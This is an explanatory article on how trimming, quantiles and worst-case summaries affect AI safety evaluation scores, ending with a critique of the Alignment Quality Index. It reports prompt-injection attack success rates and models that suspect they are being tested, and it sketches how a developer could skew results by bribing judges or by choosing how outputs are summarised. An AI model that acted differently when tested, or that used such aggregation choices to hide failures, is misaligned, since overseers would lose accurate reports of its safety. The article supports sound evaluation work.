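# Trimming outlier scores in AI safety evaluation: stability against hidden failures

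## What does a safety evaluation do with many scores, and what is an outlier among them?

A safety evaluation measures how often and how badly a language model does something it should not, such as helping to build a weapon or obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a web page. The evaluation produces many outputs, each of which is one response or, for an agent (a model that works through a task with tools), one complete run. A judge scores each output, and a calculation combines the scores into a single figure for comparing models.

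Trimming is one way to do that calculation. The evaluator discards a fixed share of the most extreme scores and summarises the rest. This can make the result more stable, because a figure that depends on one extreme output can change sharply when the same test runs again. But in a safety test, the extreme outputs may be what the evaluator was looking for. How serious this risk is depends on where the extremes come from and what the rest of the calculation does with them.

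### From prompt to reported number

In a small imaginary evaluation, an evaluator writes forty requests that the model ought to refuse and sends each one to the model ten times, which gives 400 outputs. A judge, who may be a person, a classifier or a second language model, gives each output a harm score between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning more harmful. The evaluator combines the ten scores for each prompt, then combines the forty results into one number to report.

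Sending the same prompt ten times is useful because the outputs differ. A language model writes in tokens, which are roughly fragments of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose that, for some prompt, the first token has a 99% chance of opening a refusal and a 1% chance of opening a compliant answer. About one output in a hundred will wrongly begin to comply, and because every later token depends on the earlier ones, that output can end up nothing like the other ninety-nine.

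A setting called temperature changes these odds by raising the ratio between any two token probabilities to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature. Odds of 99 to 1 against the compliant opening at temperature 1 become about 10 to 1 at temperature 2, so the opening appears about 9% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the odds become 9,801 to 1. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so a test at that setting would never show this failure.

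Adversarial decoding means generating text with prompts, sampling settings or repeated attempts chosen to bring out unsafe outputs. Raising the temperature can be a mild form of it. Simply repeating the attempt also works. If each output has a 1% chance of a compliant opening, a hundred attempts produce at least one with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An evaluator who deliberately searches for an extreme output and then trims it from the results discards what the search was meant to find.

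### Ten scores and their summaries

Suppose the judge gives the ten outputs for one prompt these harm scores, in ascending order: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.95. The first nine outputs are refusals of varying quality, and the last appears to give the user what they asked for.

| Summary | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | the total, 1.50, divided by 10 | 0.15 |
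| Maximum | the highest score | 0.95 |
| Median | midway between the fifth and sixth scores | 0.055 |
| 90% quantile | the ninth score, which leaves one in ten above it | 0.12 |
| Trimmed mean | drop the top 10%, then divide 0.55 by 9 | 0.061 |
| Capped mean | count 0.95 as 0.12, then divide 0.67 by 10 | 0.067 |

The maximum is a worst-case score, that is, a summary that depends on the single most extreme output. A quantile is the value below which a stated share of the scores lies, and the median is simply the 50% quantile. Trimming takes the extreme score out of the list altogether. Capping, which statisticians call winsorising, leaves it in and pulls it back to a limit, in this case the next-highest score. (Expected shortfall goes the other way and averages only the worst share of the scores.)

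If we replace the 0.95 with 0.13, the score for a slightly clumsy refusal, the mean falls from 0.15 to 0.068 and the maximum from 0.95 to 0.13. The other four summaries do not change. Statisticians consider this insensitivity a strength and measure it by the breakdown point, the smallest share of scores that can move a summary arbitrarily far if they become extreme enough.

With few scores, "we trimmed 5%" does not fully describe a method. Five per cent of ten scores is half a score, so a 5% trim removes nothing if the evaluator rounds down and a tenth of the data if the evaluator rounds up. The 95% quantile of the same list is 0.95 under one common convention and about 0.58 under another, which interpolates between the ninth and tenth scores. Trimming both ends, the usual practice in statistics, would also discard the harmless 0.02 and give a mean of 0.066.

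Many safety evaluations use only two scores, 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. The mean is then the failure rate, and the maximum records only whether the model failed at least once.

### Where an extreme can drop out

Evaluators summarise scores over the outputs for one prompt, over prompts, and sometimes over repeated runs of a whole test. An extreme score can disappear at any of these levels. *Best Practices for Evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), explains that the institute's evaluation framework, Inspect, first combines repeated runs of the same item and then combines the items.

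For the first of these steps, UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* lists the following built-in options:

- the mean, which is the default, the median, and the mode (the most common score);
- "majority", the score that more than half of the runs share;
- the maximum;
- "pass at k", the estimated probability of at least one success in k attempts;
- "pass k", the estimated probability that all k attempts succeed;
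- "at least k", which gives 1 if k or more runs succeed and 0 otherwise;
- "collect", which keeps every score in a list.

Inspect has no built-in trimmed mean and no built-in quantile except the median, but evaluators can write a custom function to compute either.

The choice among the existing options can decide the result. If each of the forty prompts in the 400-output example produces one harmful output, scored 1, and nine safe ones, scored 0, the mean gives a failure rate of 10%. The median, the mode and the majority give 0%, "pass at 5" gives 50%, and the maximum gives 100%. Once the evaluator has taken the median for each prompt, the second step can't recover the failures, because all forty medians are 0.

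The effect of taking the maximum depends on the direction of the scale. Inspect's terms come from tests of ability, where 1 stands for a correct answer. If an evaluator follows that convention and gives safe outputs a 1, the maximum selects the best of the ten outputs, so a prompt counts as safe if the model refused even once. The list has no minimum, but "pass k" can serve the same purpose. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer* defines it as C(s, k) / C(n, k), where n is the number of outputs and s is the number of successes. This is the share of groups of k outputs that contain only successes. If nine of ten outputs are safe, pass k is 0.5 for k = 5 and 0 for k = 10.

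Outputs can also be left out of the results without a decision to trim them. When a judge fails to produce a usable score, Inspect can mark the output as unscored, and the summaries then generally skip it. With a panel of model judges, the default rule leaves an output unscored unless more than half of them agree. If a two-judge panel disagrees about a borderline answer, that answer is therefore dropped from the result. Borderline answers probably divide judges more often than plain refusals do, so the loss may not be random.

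### One system card, several kinds of number

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, contains examples of nearly every choice above.

Its results on prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) explicitly depend on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan built the benchmark with UK AISI and other partners, and it uses 1,130 attacks that had worked well across different models. An attacker has a 0.2% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 given one attempt and a 2.0% chance given fifteen. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, the figures are 0.5% and 5.5%.

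Reporting the success rates for both one attempt and fifteen attempts is informative because neither can be calculated from the other. A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of fifteen would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the card reports 20.0%. Presumably the successes are concentrated in certain scenarios, where an attacker who succeeds once could succeed again.

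A second test, in coding environments, shows the bunching more directly. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, or about 45 of 8,000, and these successes occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios (33%). In a similar test of computer use, the success rate per attempt was almost the same, 0.54%, but only 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) had any success. The average over attempts therefore hardly distinguishes the two results, while the share of scenarios with at least one success does. Trimming the worst 5% of the coding attempts, or 400, would have removed every success and reduced the average to zero.

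The scenario count is also sensitive to chance, because one lucky attempt in 200 is enough to add a scenario to the count. In the same coding results, when Anthropic added a safeguard that inspects incoming material for injected instructions, the success rate per attempt against another model, Claude Mythos 5, fell slightly, from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. The rise is more likely due to chance than to the safeguard, since it is hard to see why a filter would open new scenarios to attack.

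Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports averages. It ran 61 malicious prompts ten times each through its coding agent, Claude Code, and reports that Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the time. The model could have produced that figure by giving in to seven of the prompts nearly every time, or to every prompt about one time in ten. Anthropic also tested simulated influence campaigns on a version of the model with reduced safety training, where a higher score means a more capable campaign. It reports the median of eight attempts, which was 23.5 out of 32 points in one scenario and 26.0 in the other. The median of eight lies midway between the fourth and fifth scores, so the three best campaigns could have earned full marks without changing the published figure. The median is reasonable for describing a typical campaign, but less so if a real operator would run eight and keep the best.

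Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5, and its September *System Card* (2026) shows results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it reports. Counting by attempts has also spread beyond developers' own documents. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's public tracker gives the share of cases in which an attack on a model succeeds within 15 attempts, from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia.

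### What "outlier" can mean

The 0.95 in the list of ten is an outlier in the loose sense that it is far from the other scores. We can't tell from the number alone why it is so far from them.

An outlier may be an accurate score for a rare harmful output. The model complied with the prompt, as it does one time in ten or one time in a thousand, and the judge scored the answer correctly. Removing that score discards a valid observation of the model's behavior.

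A high score may also be wrong. For example, the model may have repeated the dangerous request while refusing it, and the judge may have mistaken the repetition for compliance. Dropping such a score makes the summary more accurate, though correcting it would be better. Judges also rate some harmful outputs as safe, but trimming the highest scores doesn't remove these errors because they are among the low scores. Evaluators treat judge error as a separate problem, and UK AISI published a statistical framework for checking model judges in July 2025.

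The remaining possibility is that the judge scored the output correctly but the run did not test what the evaluator intended. A tool may have crashed halfway through, or the model may have noticed that the situation was artificial. This is one reason evaluators read transcripts, the full records of what an agent did. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* starts with the share of hacking exercises that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, which was 55% for the newest models in the study. It then examines the transcripts for problems that would make such figures unrepresentative.

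Invalid runs need not look extreme. In *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, Irarrázaval (2026) describes inviting strangers to email an AI assistant and trick it into revealing a secret file. More than 6,000 emails arrived and the secret never leaked. But the assistant had been reading the emails in batches, and when a batch opened with obvious attacks, it became more likely to treat the rest as attacks too. Irarrázaval concluded that this had "contaminated the experiment" and changed the set-up so that the assistant read each email afresh. On a harm scale, every contaminated run would have scored zero, like the valid ones, so trimming would have left them all in place.

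The same difficulty can affect a whole evaluation. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic accepts that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict, and it also uses monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research (the study of a model's internal workings).

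## Why do worst-case scores jump from run to run, and how does trimming steady them?

A maximum depends on whether an extreme score, whether genuine or mistaken, happened to turn up during the test. The chance of this grows with the number of outputs. If each output is independently harmful with probability p, the probability that at least one of n outputs is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a model that fails once in a thousand outputs on average, this probability is 2.5% with 25 outputs, 63.2% with 1,000 and 99.995% with 10,000.

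An evaluator who reports only whether a model ever failed will almost always call the same model safe after 25 outputs and unsafe after 10,000. Repeated runs of either test will therefore usually agree. At 693 outputs, however, the chance of seeing a failure is one half, so two runs will disagree half the time.

Comparing models this way is riskier still, because the safer model can look worse if it is tested on more outputs. A model that fails once in a hundred outputs has a 78% chance of producing no failures in a 25-output test, while a model that fails a tenth as often has almost no chance of producing none in 10,000. If the evaluator sends the same few prompts repeatedly, the chance of seeing a failure still grows with the number of outputs, but usually more slowly than the formula predicts, because failures tend to cluster, as the successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol probably did.

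### Thin and heavy tails

A harm score on a 0 to 1 scale can't exceed 1, but straight-line distances between a model's internal representations have no fixed upper limit, so their maximum can keep growing as the test gets longer. How fast it grows depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly large values become rare.

The table compares two textbook cases. The thin-tailed one is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The heavy-tailed one is a Pareto distribution in which a value exceeds x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1.

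| Number of scores | Expected maximum, thin tail | Expected maximum, heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 56 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |

The maximum of n scores grows very slowly under the thin tail, roughly like the square root of the logarithm of n, but under the heavy tail it grows like the square root of n. With the heavy tail, 400 times as many scores therefore give a maximum about 20 times as high.

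The heavy-tailed maximum also varies far more from run to run. If an evaluator ran the 10,000-score test many times, the middle half of the maxima would lie between about 3.6 and 4.0 for the thin-tailed distances and between about 85 and 186 for the heavy-tailed ones. An evaluator who didn't know which kind of tail the distances had could easily mistake a doubling between two runs for a change in the model.

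### When one output belongs to many pairs

Scores built from pairs of outputs have a further weakness, because each output belongs to many pairs. A hundred outputs form 4,950 pairs, with each output in 99 of them. One unusual output can therefore be part of both the closest pair and the most distant pair in a calculation.

The Dunn index, which Joseph Dunn introduced in 1974, is an example. It measures how well a method has sorted data into groups, or clusters, by dividing the smallest distance between two points in different groups by the largest distance between two points in the same group. A high value means tight groups that are far apart. ClustEval's *Dunn Index (R)* describes the index as "prone to outliers" because the calculation uses only the smallest and largest distances.

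Suppose 50 safe outputs lie evenly along a line from 0 to 1, and 50 unsafe outputs lie evenly from 5 to 6. The Dunn index is the gap between the groups divided by the width of the wider one. Here the gap is 4 and both groups have width 1, so the index is 4. Adding one unsafe output at 1.5 shrinks the gap to 0.5 and widens the unsafe group to 4.5, so a single output among 101 cuts the index to 0.11, a thirty-sixth of its earlier value.

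Bezdek and Pal (1998), in *Some new indexes of cluster validity*, criticised the index for being too sensitive to noisy clusters and proposed more general versions that are less affected by outliers. In their numerical examples, the minimum distance between two groups was the least reliable measure of separation when the groups formed rounded clouds. One natural change is to use average distances instead of extremes, so that a stray output still affects the score without dominating it. In the example above, dividing the average distance between the groups by the larger of the two average distances within a group gives 14.4 before the stray output joins the other hundred and 10.0 afterwards.

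### How much one score can move a summary

Averaging spreads the influence of a score without limiting it, and a sufficiently large distance can still drag an average anywhere. Trimming does set a limit. To see how, take 99 distances spread evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, then add one distance of 1,000. (The quantile here interpolates between neighbouring scores.)

| Summary | Before | After | Breakdown point |
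|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 10.50 | a single score |
| Maximum | 0.99 | 1,000 | a single score |
| Trimmed mean, 5% off each end | 0.50 | 0.505 | just over 5% |
| Median | 0.50 | 0.505 | 50% |
| 95% quantile | 0.941 | 0.951 | about 5% |

If the added distance were a million, the mean and the maximum would move again, and the other three would stay exactly where they are. Statisticians call the effect of one added point its influence. For a point x added to a large set of n scores, it works out as follows:

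- The mean moves by about (x − mean)/n, which has no limit.
- The maximum moves all the way to x if x is the new highest score, and otherwise doesn't move.
- The trimmed mean moves up by at most about (c − w)/(n(1 − 2a)), where a is the share trimmed from each end, c is the upper cutoff and w is the capped mean.
- The quantile at level q moves up by about q/(nf) if x lies above it and down by about (1 − q)/(nf) if x lies below. Here f is the density at the quantile, that is, how closely the scores are packed there. The median is the case q = 0.5.

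The protection ends abruptly at the breakdown point. If six of the hundred distances were 1,000, the trim would remove five, and the sixth would raise the trimmed mean to about 11.6. The 95% quantile would jump to 1,000. A 0 to 1 harm scale limits how far the result can move, but an evaluator can still use the breakdown point to work out how many scores of 1 it takes to control the result.

### Why a quantile can be unstable too

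The influence formula for a quantile also shows how much it varies between runs. In a large sample, a share 1 − q of the scores each push the quantile up by q/(nf), and a share q each push it down by (1 − q)/(nf). The average squared push is q(1 − q)/(nf)². Adding up n independent pushes gives the large-sample variance:

variance of the quantile ≈ q(1 − q) / (n f²)

For the heavy-tailed distribution above, this estimate varies much less than the maximum. The 95% quantile is 4.47, and in half of all 10,000-score tests the estimate would fall between about 4.41 and 4.54. The corresponding range for the maximum was 85 to 186.

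But the variance is divided by the square of the density f, so where scores are sparse, f is small and the variance is large. With 400 scores from a standard normal distribution, the standard deviation from run to run is 0.05 for the mean, 0.06 for the median, 0.11 for the 95% quantile, 0.19 for the 99% quantile and about 0.38 for the maximum. A quantile far enough into the tail therefore loses much of the stability it was chosen for.

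The problem can be worse for safety scores, because they often cluster near 0 for refusals and near 1 for compliant answers, with little in between. If the quantile falls in that gap, f is close to zero and the formula breaks down. Suppose an evaluator scores 400 outputs and reports the 95% quantile as the 380th score in ascending order. The reported score is near 0 if 20 or fewer outputs are compliant, but near 1 if 21 or more are.

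For a model that truly fails 5% of the time, about 44% of tests would give a result near 1. That share would be about 13% at a failure rate of 4% and about 76% at 6%. The plain failure rate would be much steadier, with a standard deviation of around one percentage point. A trimmed mean also avoids the sudden switch, because once the failures outnumber the scores that the trim removes, each extra failure raises the average only slightly.

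So a quantile works well when scores are plentiful and continuous around the chosen level. An evaluator can check this by plotting them.

### Reinforcement learning and the middle half

Scores were also hard to repeat in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Two runs of the same algorithm can score very differently because of chance events during learning. Researchers often compare algorithms on a set of Atari video games, typically with only 3 to 10 runs per game because training is expensive.

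Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, measured how much this mattered. They trained each of five well-known algorithms 100 times on each of 26 games, then repeatedly drew small sets of these runs to imitate published experiments. A score of 0 meant random play and 1 meant an average human player.

The median across games, the usual summary at the time, needed about 50 to 100 runs before its uncertainty became small. In one test, the researchers compared an algorithm with a copy whose scores they had artificially raised. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. When they compared the algorithm with an unaltered copy, differences of 20% were still possible after 100 runs.

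The mean had a different problem, which was that a single game could inflate it. On a larger set of 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond. One such score adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on the other 54 games combined.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, a 25% trimmed mean that discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. With ten runs on each of 26 games, it drops 65 scores at each end and averages the middle 130, a far heavier cut than a 5% trim. The interquartile mean gave much narrower uncertainty ranges than the median and could detect the same improvement with far fewer runs. *Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) reports it alongside the ordinary mean because unusual runs affect the interquartile mean less.

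Agarwal and colleagues also found maxima misleading in practice. Some earlier papers had reported the best score an algorithm reached during training, while others had averaged the scores at the end. Partly because of this difference, the algorithm CURL had appeared better than another algorithm, DER. When the researchers scored DER by CURL's method, DER's results were far above those published for CURL, and their 100-run comparison strongly supported DER as the better algorithm.

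Alongside the interquartile mean, they recommended plotting the share of runs above every possible score and reporting an "optimality gap", the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. The rankings changed with the choice of summary. Recent algorithms generally improved on their predecessors by the median or interquartile mean, but seemed to do worse on the games where performance was below human level. That weakness may be acceptable to someone choosing a learning algorithm. If low scores stood for dangerous behaviour, it would be a reason to look first at the lowest quarter of scores, which the interquartile mean discards.

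### Medical imaging and the 95% Hausdorff distance

Medical image segmentation is a closer parallel to pairwise scores, because its standard worst-case measure is a maximum of distances. A program draws the outline of an organ or a tumour on a scan, and an evaluator compares it with an expert's outline. For every point on each outline, the evaluator finds the distance to the nearest point on the other. The Hausdorff distance is the largest of these distances.

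One misplaced pixel can determine the Hausdorff distance, because it is a maximum. If every point on an outline is within 1 mm of the reference except for a stray pixel 60 mm away, the Hausdorff distance is 60 mm. The 95% Hausdorff distance uses the 95% quantile instead of the maximum, so here it would be at most 1 mm. *Mandible Segmentation of Dental CBCT Scans Affected by Metal Artifacts* traces the idea to the partial Hausdorff distance of the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher.

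Trimming is now common in medical image segmentation. *Recent Advances in Fibrosis and Scar Segmentation From Cardiac MRI* says researchers do not generally recommend the plain Hausdorff distance because noise and outliers are common in medical images. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) lists the plain and 95% versions as the most widely used measures of boundary accuracy, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) still describes the 95% version as important.

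*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to choosing such measures, gives more conditional advice. It recommends the percentile version if the evaluator wants to disregard spatial outliers, for instance because a single wrongly labelled pixel in the reference could distort the result. If the outliers themselves are of interest, the plain maximum is still appropriate.

Different definitions of the 95% distance can also change the score. *A Comprehensive Survey of Medical Image Segmentation* pools the distances from both outlines before taking the quantile, while *Mandible Segmentation of Dental CBCT Scans* calculates a 95% distance in each direction and uses the larger. For example, an expert might mark a large tumour with 92 boundary points and a small one with 8, and a program might trace the large one perfectly but miss the small one. The pooled version gives a perfect score of 0 because the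 8 missed points are only 4.2% of the pooled total of 192, but they are 8% of the expert's 100 points, which raises the two-direction score above 0.

Scores also vary with the software used to compute them. Podobnik and Vrtovec (2024), in *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation*, compared 11 open-source tools for these measures and found critical differences that most researchers had not noticed. In one *MeshMetrics* (2025) example, software also called Metrics Reloaded gave a 95% distance 84.8 mm lower than the MeshMetrics tool. Google DeepMind's tool differed from MeshMetrics by only 0.03 mm, which makes an error in MeshMetrics less likely.

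The cause was the instability that the variance formula predicts. One outline had several separate pieces, so the distances fell into groups with gaps between them. The Metrics Reloaded software counted boundary points without allowing for the length of boundary each represented, which moved the 95% mark from one group to another and made the result jump by more than 8 cm.

Critics also note that boundary distances miss some errors, with or without trimming. *Novel Methods for Catheter and Guidewire Segmentation in X-ray Fluoroscopy* (2026) points out that a program can draw a thin wire in disconnected fragments and still score well. If the drawing of a 200 mm guidewire is perfect except for a 4 mm break, no point on the real wire is more than 2 mm from the drawn one. The plain Hausdorff distance is then 2 mm and the 95% version is 0, although the break might matter a good deal to a surgeon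 following the wire on a screen.

*Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* notes that the 95% version also doesn't help when the expert's outline is itself doubtful. Dropping the top 5% of errors can remove a few wrong points, but if the expert has misplaced a third of the boundary, most of the resulting errors remain.

### The case for trimming

The first reason to trim scores in a safety evaluation is that a developer judged on the maximum can improve the expected result by testing less. A model that fails once in a thousand outputs has a 97.5% chance of a perfect record after 25 outputs and almost no chance after 10,000, so more careful testing makes the developer look worse. A trimmed mean or a 95% quantile has roughly the same expected value in both tests, and the larger test measures it more precisely.

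Stable scores also help directly with safety, because a developer needs to know whether a new version of a model behaves worse than the old one before releasing it. If the score can double or halve by chance, the developer can easily dismiss a real deterioration as noise, and may need many more runs to confirm it. The experience with Atari suggests that a less noisy summary can reveal a modest change using only as many runs as people are willing to do.

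A third argument concerns manipulation. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, used trimming to defend an image classifier against an attacker who tampers with its examples. The classifier receives a few labelled pictures of each class, typically ten, and assigns a new picture to the class whose examples are closest to it, measured by the distance between internal representations. An attacker who replaces some of the examples can change those distances at will.

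The defence sorts the distances for each class, drops the M largest and the M smallest, and uses the rest. It treats the distances between the examples and a written label for the class in the same way. Suppose there are ten distances and M is 4, so only the fifth and sixth count. An attacker who controls one example can shift this pair by at most one place along the sorted list, to the fourth and fifth or the sixth and seventh of the original distances. An attacker who controls two can shift it by at most two places. The researchers could therefore calculate how far any attack could move the score, and prove for particular pictures that no attack of a given size would change the answer.

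The proof assumes that the attacker controls at most M examples in a class. If the attacker controls more and distances have no upper limit, the possible damage is also unlimited, as the breakdown point implies. Lai and colleagues mostly used cosine distance, which depends on the angle between two representations and can't exceed 2. This limit gives a weak guarantee even when the attacker controls more than M examples.

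With three tampered examples, the method classified 96% of test pictures from one standard image set correctly and with proof. An earlier method that trims distances but ignores the written labels reached 72%, and two methods based on voting reached 60% and 48%. With five tampered examples, all four methods fell to zero. The test used only about 50 pictures, and on a set of bird photographs the earlier trimming method tied with the better voting method at 66%. Much of the new method's advantage evidently came from the written labels. The mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence for trimming than the accuracy figures.

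The same guarantee could protect harm scores from dishonest or compromised judges. Suppose ten judges score one harmful output. Seven honest judges give it 0.9, and three bribed by the developer give it 0, so the mean is 0.63. Dropping the three highest and three lowest scores restores the mean to 0.9. Dropping only the three highest lowers it to 0.51, because this removes three honest scores and keeps all the false ones. Trimming only the top protects against judges who exaggerate harm, but a developer usually wants harm to be understated.

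This example works because all ten judges are measuring the same thing, so a score far from the others is suspicious. Ten outputs from a model are separate events, and one can differ from the rest even if no one made a mistake. The risk of manipulation is therefore a much clearer reason to trim across judges than across outputs.

### Removing outputs or removing distances

For scores built from pairs of outputs, an evaluator also has to choose whether to trim whole outputs or individual distances. The Alignment Quality Index, a 2025 score for comparing safe and unsafe outputs, trims individual distances.

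In *A Robust Persistent Homology*, Mahato and Dhar (2025) trim a data set to recover its shape, such as a ring, when stray points obscure it. They calculate each point's average distance to all the others, then discard a chosen share of the points with the highest averages and another share with the lowest.

In their first simulation, 120 of the 200 points lay near a circle. The other 80 formed five clusters of 16, one in the middle of the circle and four outside it. To look for a ring, the researchers linked points within a certain distance and gradually increased that distance. A hole that lasts over a wide range of distances probably reflects a real feature of the data. With all 200 points, the main hole lasted over a range of 0.358. After the researchers removed the 30% of points with the highest averages and the 8% with the lowest, that range increased to 0.954.

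The result is impressive, but the simulation favoured the method. The four outer clusters made up 32% of the data and the central one 8%, so the trimming shares nearly matched the known contamination. On real data the right shares are unknown, and Mahato and Dhar warn that trimming too much can discard genuine signal. To choose the shares, they start from an initial level and reduce the trimming until a sufficiently long-lasting feature appears. This carries some risk of selecting whatever amount of trimming produces a clear pattern.

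Removing distances works differently, because an extreme output stays in the data as long as any of its distances remain. In a large set, the pairs that involve a small share s of the outputs make up about 2s of all pairs. Removing 5% of the distances can therefore handle outliers only up to about 2.5% of outputs, so the breakdown point is about half the share of distances removed.

In the earlier Dunn example, the index was 0.11 with one stray unsafe output at 1.5. Discarding the shortest 5% of distances between the groups and the longest 5% within each group removes all the stray output's extreme distances and raises the index to about 4.6. But with a second unsafe output at 1.5, the unsafe group has 100 unusually long internal distances. The same trim removes only 66 of them, and the index drops to about 1.1. Removing the two unsafe outputs with the largest average distance to the rest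 of their group would bring it back to 4.

Removing outputs also lets the evaluator check what was discarded. In this example, the evaluator could read both discarded outputs and find out why unsafe text was so close to the safe group. Trimming distances instead discards only numbers, nearly all of them from pairs in which one output was ordinary.

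## What does the trimmed Alignment Quality Index remove?

The Alignment Quality Index (AQI) measures how well a model separates safe text from unsafe text internally. Borah, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Beyond Refusals* (EMNLP 2025) as a check that doesn't rely on refusals alone, because a model's answers can look safe when its internal handling of a request does not. One part of the index can depend on a single pair of outputs, so they recommend cutting 5% of the distances between safe and unsafe outputs.

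The paper's formula for the trimmed Alignment Quality Index discards the pairs in which an unsafe output lies unusually close to a safe one, which are the pairs the index was meant to catch. Yet the paper justifies trimming on the grounds that some outputs lie unusually far from the safe group. The confusion arises because the paper uses the name Xie-Beni index (XBI) for two different quantities.

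### How the index works

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Borah and colleagues take a weighted average of these lists across the layers and treat the result as the coordinates of a point, one for each prompt and its output. They train the weights to push the points for safe and unsafe outputs apart, so the index starts from a representation chosen to show separation.

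The test prompts also make separation fairly easy. The safe half of the main data set, LITMUS, contains questions such as what the official language of Suriname is, while the unsafe half contains requests for help with violence, fraud and hate speech. A model could separate the two halves because their topics differ, regardless of its safety training.

Once the outputs are points, the index measures how tight the two groups are and how far apart they lie. Suppose there are n safe and m unsafe outputs. Let D be the distance between the centres of the two groups, and let W be the total scatter, which is the sum of every output's squared distance from the centre of its own group. The main text of the paper then uses two standard measures of clustering:

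- The Calinski-Harabasz index (CHI) is (B/W) × (n + m − 2), where B = nm/(n + m) × D². It is high when the groups are tight and far apart.
- The Xie-Beni index is W / ((n + m) × D²). It is low when the groups are tight and far apart.

For example, suppose 64 safe and 64 unsafe outputs have a squared distance of 0.85 between their centres and an average squared distance of 0.075 from each output to its own centre. The total scatter is then 128 × 0.075 = 9.6, the CHI is 357 and the XBI is 0.088.

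Because a low XBI is good and a high CHI is good, the two have to point the same way before they can be combined. The main text turns XBI upside down and takes a weighted sum:

AQI = λ × (1/XBI) + (1 − λ) × CHI

The weight λ is 0.5 by default. Appendix B gives a different formula, a weighted geometric mean:

AQI = (CHI/CHImax)^λ × exp(−XBI)^(1 − λ)

Here CHImax is a high value of CHI taken from a reference set of outputs. The two formulas are not interchangeable, because the weighted sum is 184 in the example, while the geometric mean is meant to lie between 0 and 1. In both, a smaller XBI raises the index.

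### CHI and XBI contain the same information

Borah and colleagues chose CHI to capture the overall separation of the groups and XBI to capture small intrusions of unsafe outputs into the safe group. With the definitions above, the two can't do different jobs. Multiplying them cancels both the scatter and the distance between the centres:

CHI × XBI = nm(n + m − 2) / (n + m)²

The right-hand side depends only on the number of outputs. With 64 outputs in each group, it is 31.5, so XBI equals 31.5 divided by CHI. If two models are tested on the same number of outputs, CHI and XBI must therefore rank them the same way.

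Borah and colleagues report that CHI alone favoured overly cautious models, while XBI alone favoured overconfident and vulnerable ones. But under the definitions in the main text, the two indices cannot disagree this way on equal batches.

It also means XBI adds very little to the weighted sum. With 64 outputs in each group, 1/XBI equals CHI divided by 31.5, so at equal weights it makes up about 3% of the total.

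Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) come close to making this relationship explicit in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, a later paper that shares several authors. They use AQI to limit how much safety a model loses when developers combine it with others, and they write both parts of the index as functions of one ratio, the squared distance between the centres divided by the scatter.

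The identity also lets us check the published numbers. An earlier preprint by Borah and colleagues has the same definitions and the same table of results for different batch sizes. The last two columns below are added for comparison.

| Outputs per group | CHI | XBI | CHI × XBI | Product the definitions require |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.6 | 0.087 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| 32 | 21.3 | 0.092 | 2.0 | 15.5 |
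| 64 | 18.9 | 0.095 | 1.8 | 31.5 |
| 128 | 18.2 | 0.097 | 1.8 | 63.5 |

The product should grow more than eightfold from the first row to the last, but it falls slightly. Averaging over many batches can't explain this, because when two positive quantities always multiply to the same constant, the product of their averages is at least that constant, and here it is far below. Assuming that the batch sizes count both groups together wouldn't help either, since the required products would still be 3.5, 7.5, 15.5 and 31.5.

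The AQI values in the same table, 0.76, 0.71, 0.67 and 0.65, fit the geometric mean in Appendix B if the two parts have equal weight and CHImax is about 38.6. Under these assumptions, nearly all of the decline comes from CHI. Its fall from 24.6 to 18.2 lowers the index by 14%, while the rise in XBI from 0.087 to 0.097 lowers it by 0.5%.

### The second Xie-Beni index

When Borah and colleagues come to outliers, in Appendix G, they define XBI differently. They compare every safe output with every unsafe output and take the smallest result:

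XBI = minimum over all safe-unsafe pairs of [squared distance + λ(1 − cosine)]

The cosine term compares the directions of the two points, and λ is now the weight on that term. This version does not use group centres or scatter. It is a worst-case score and, apart from the cosine term, resembles the numerator of the Dunn index.

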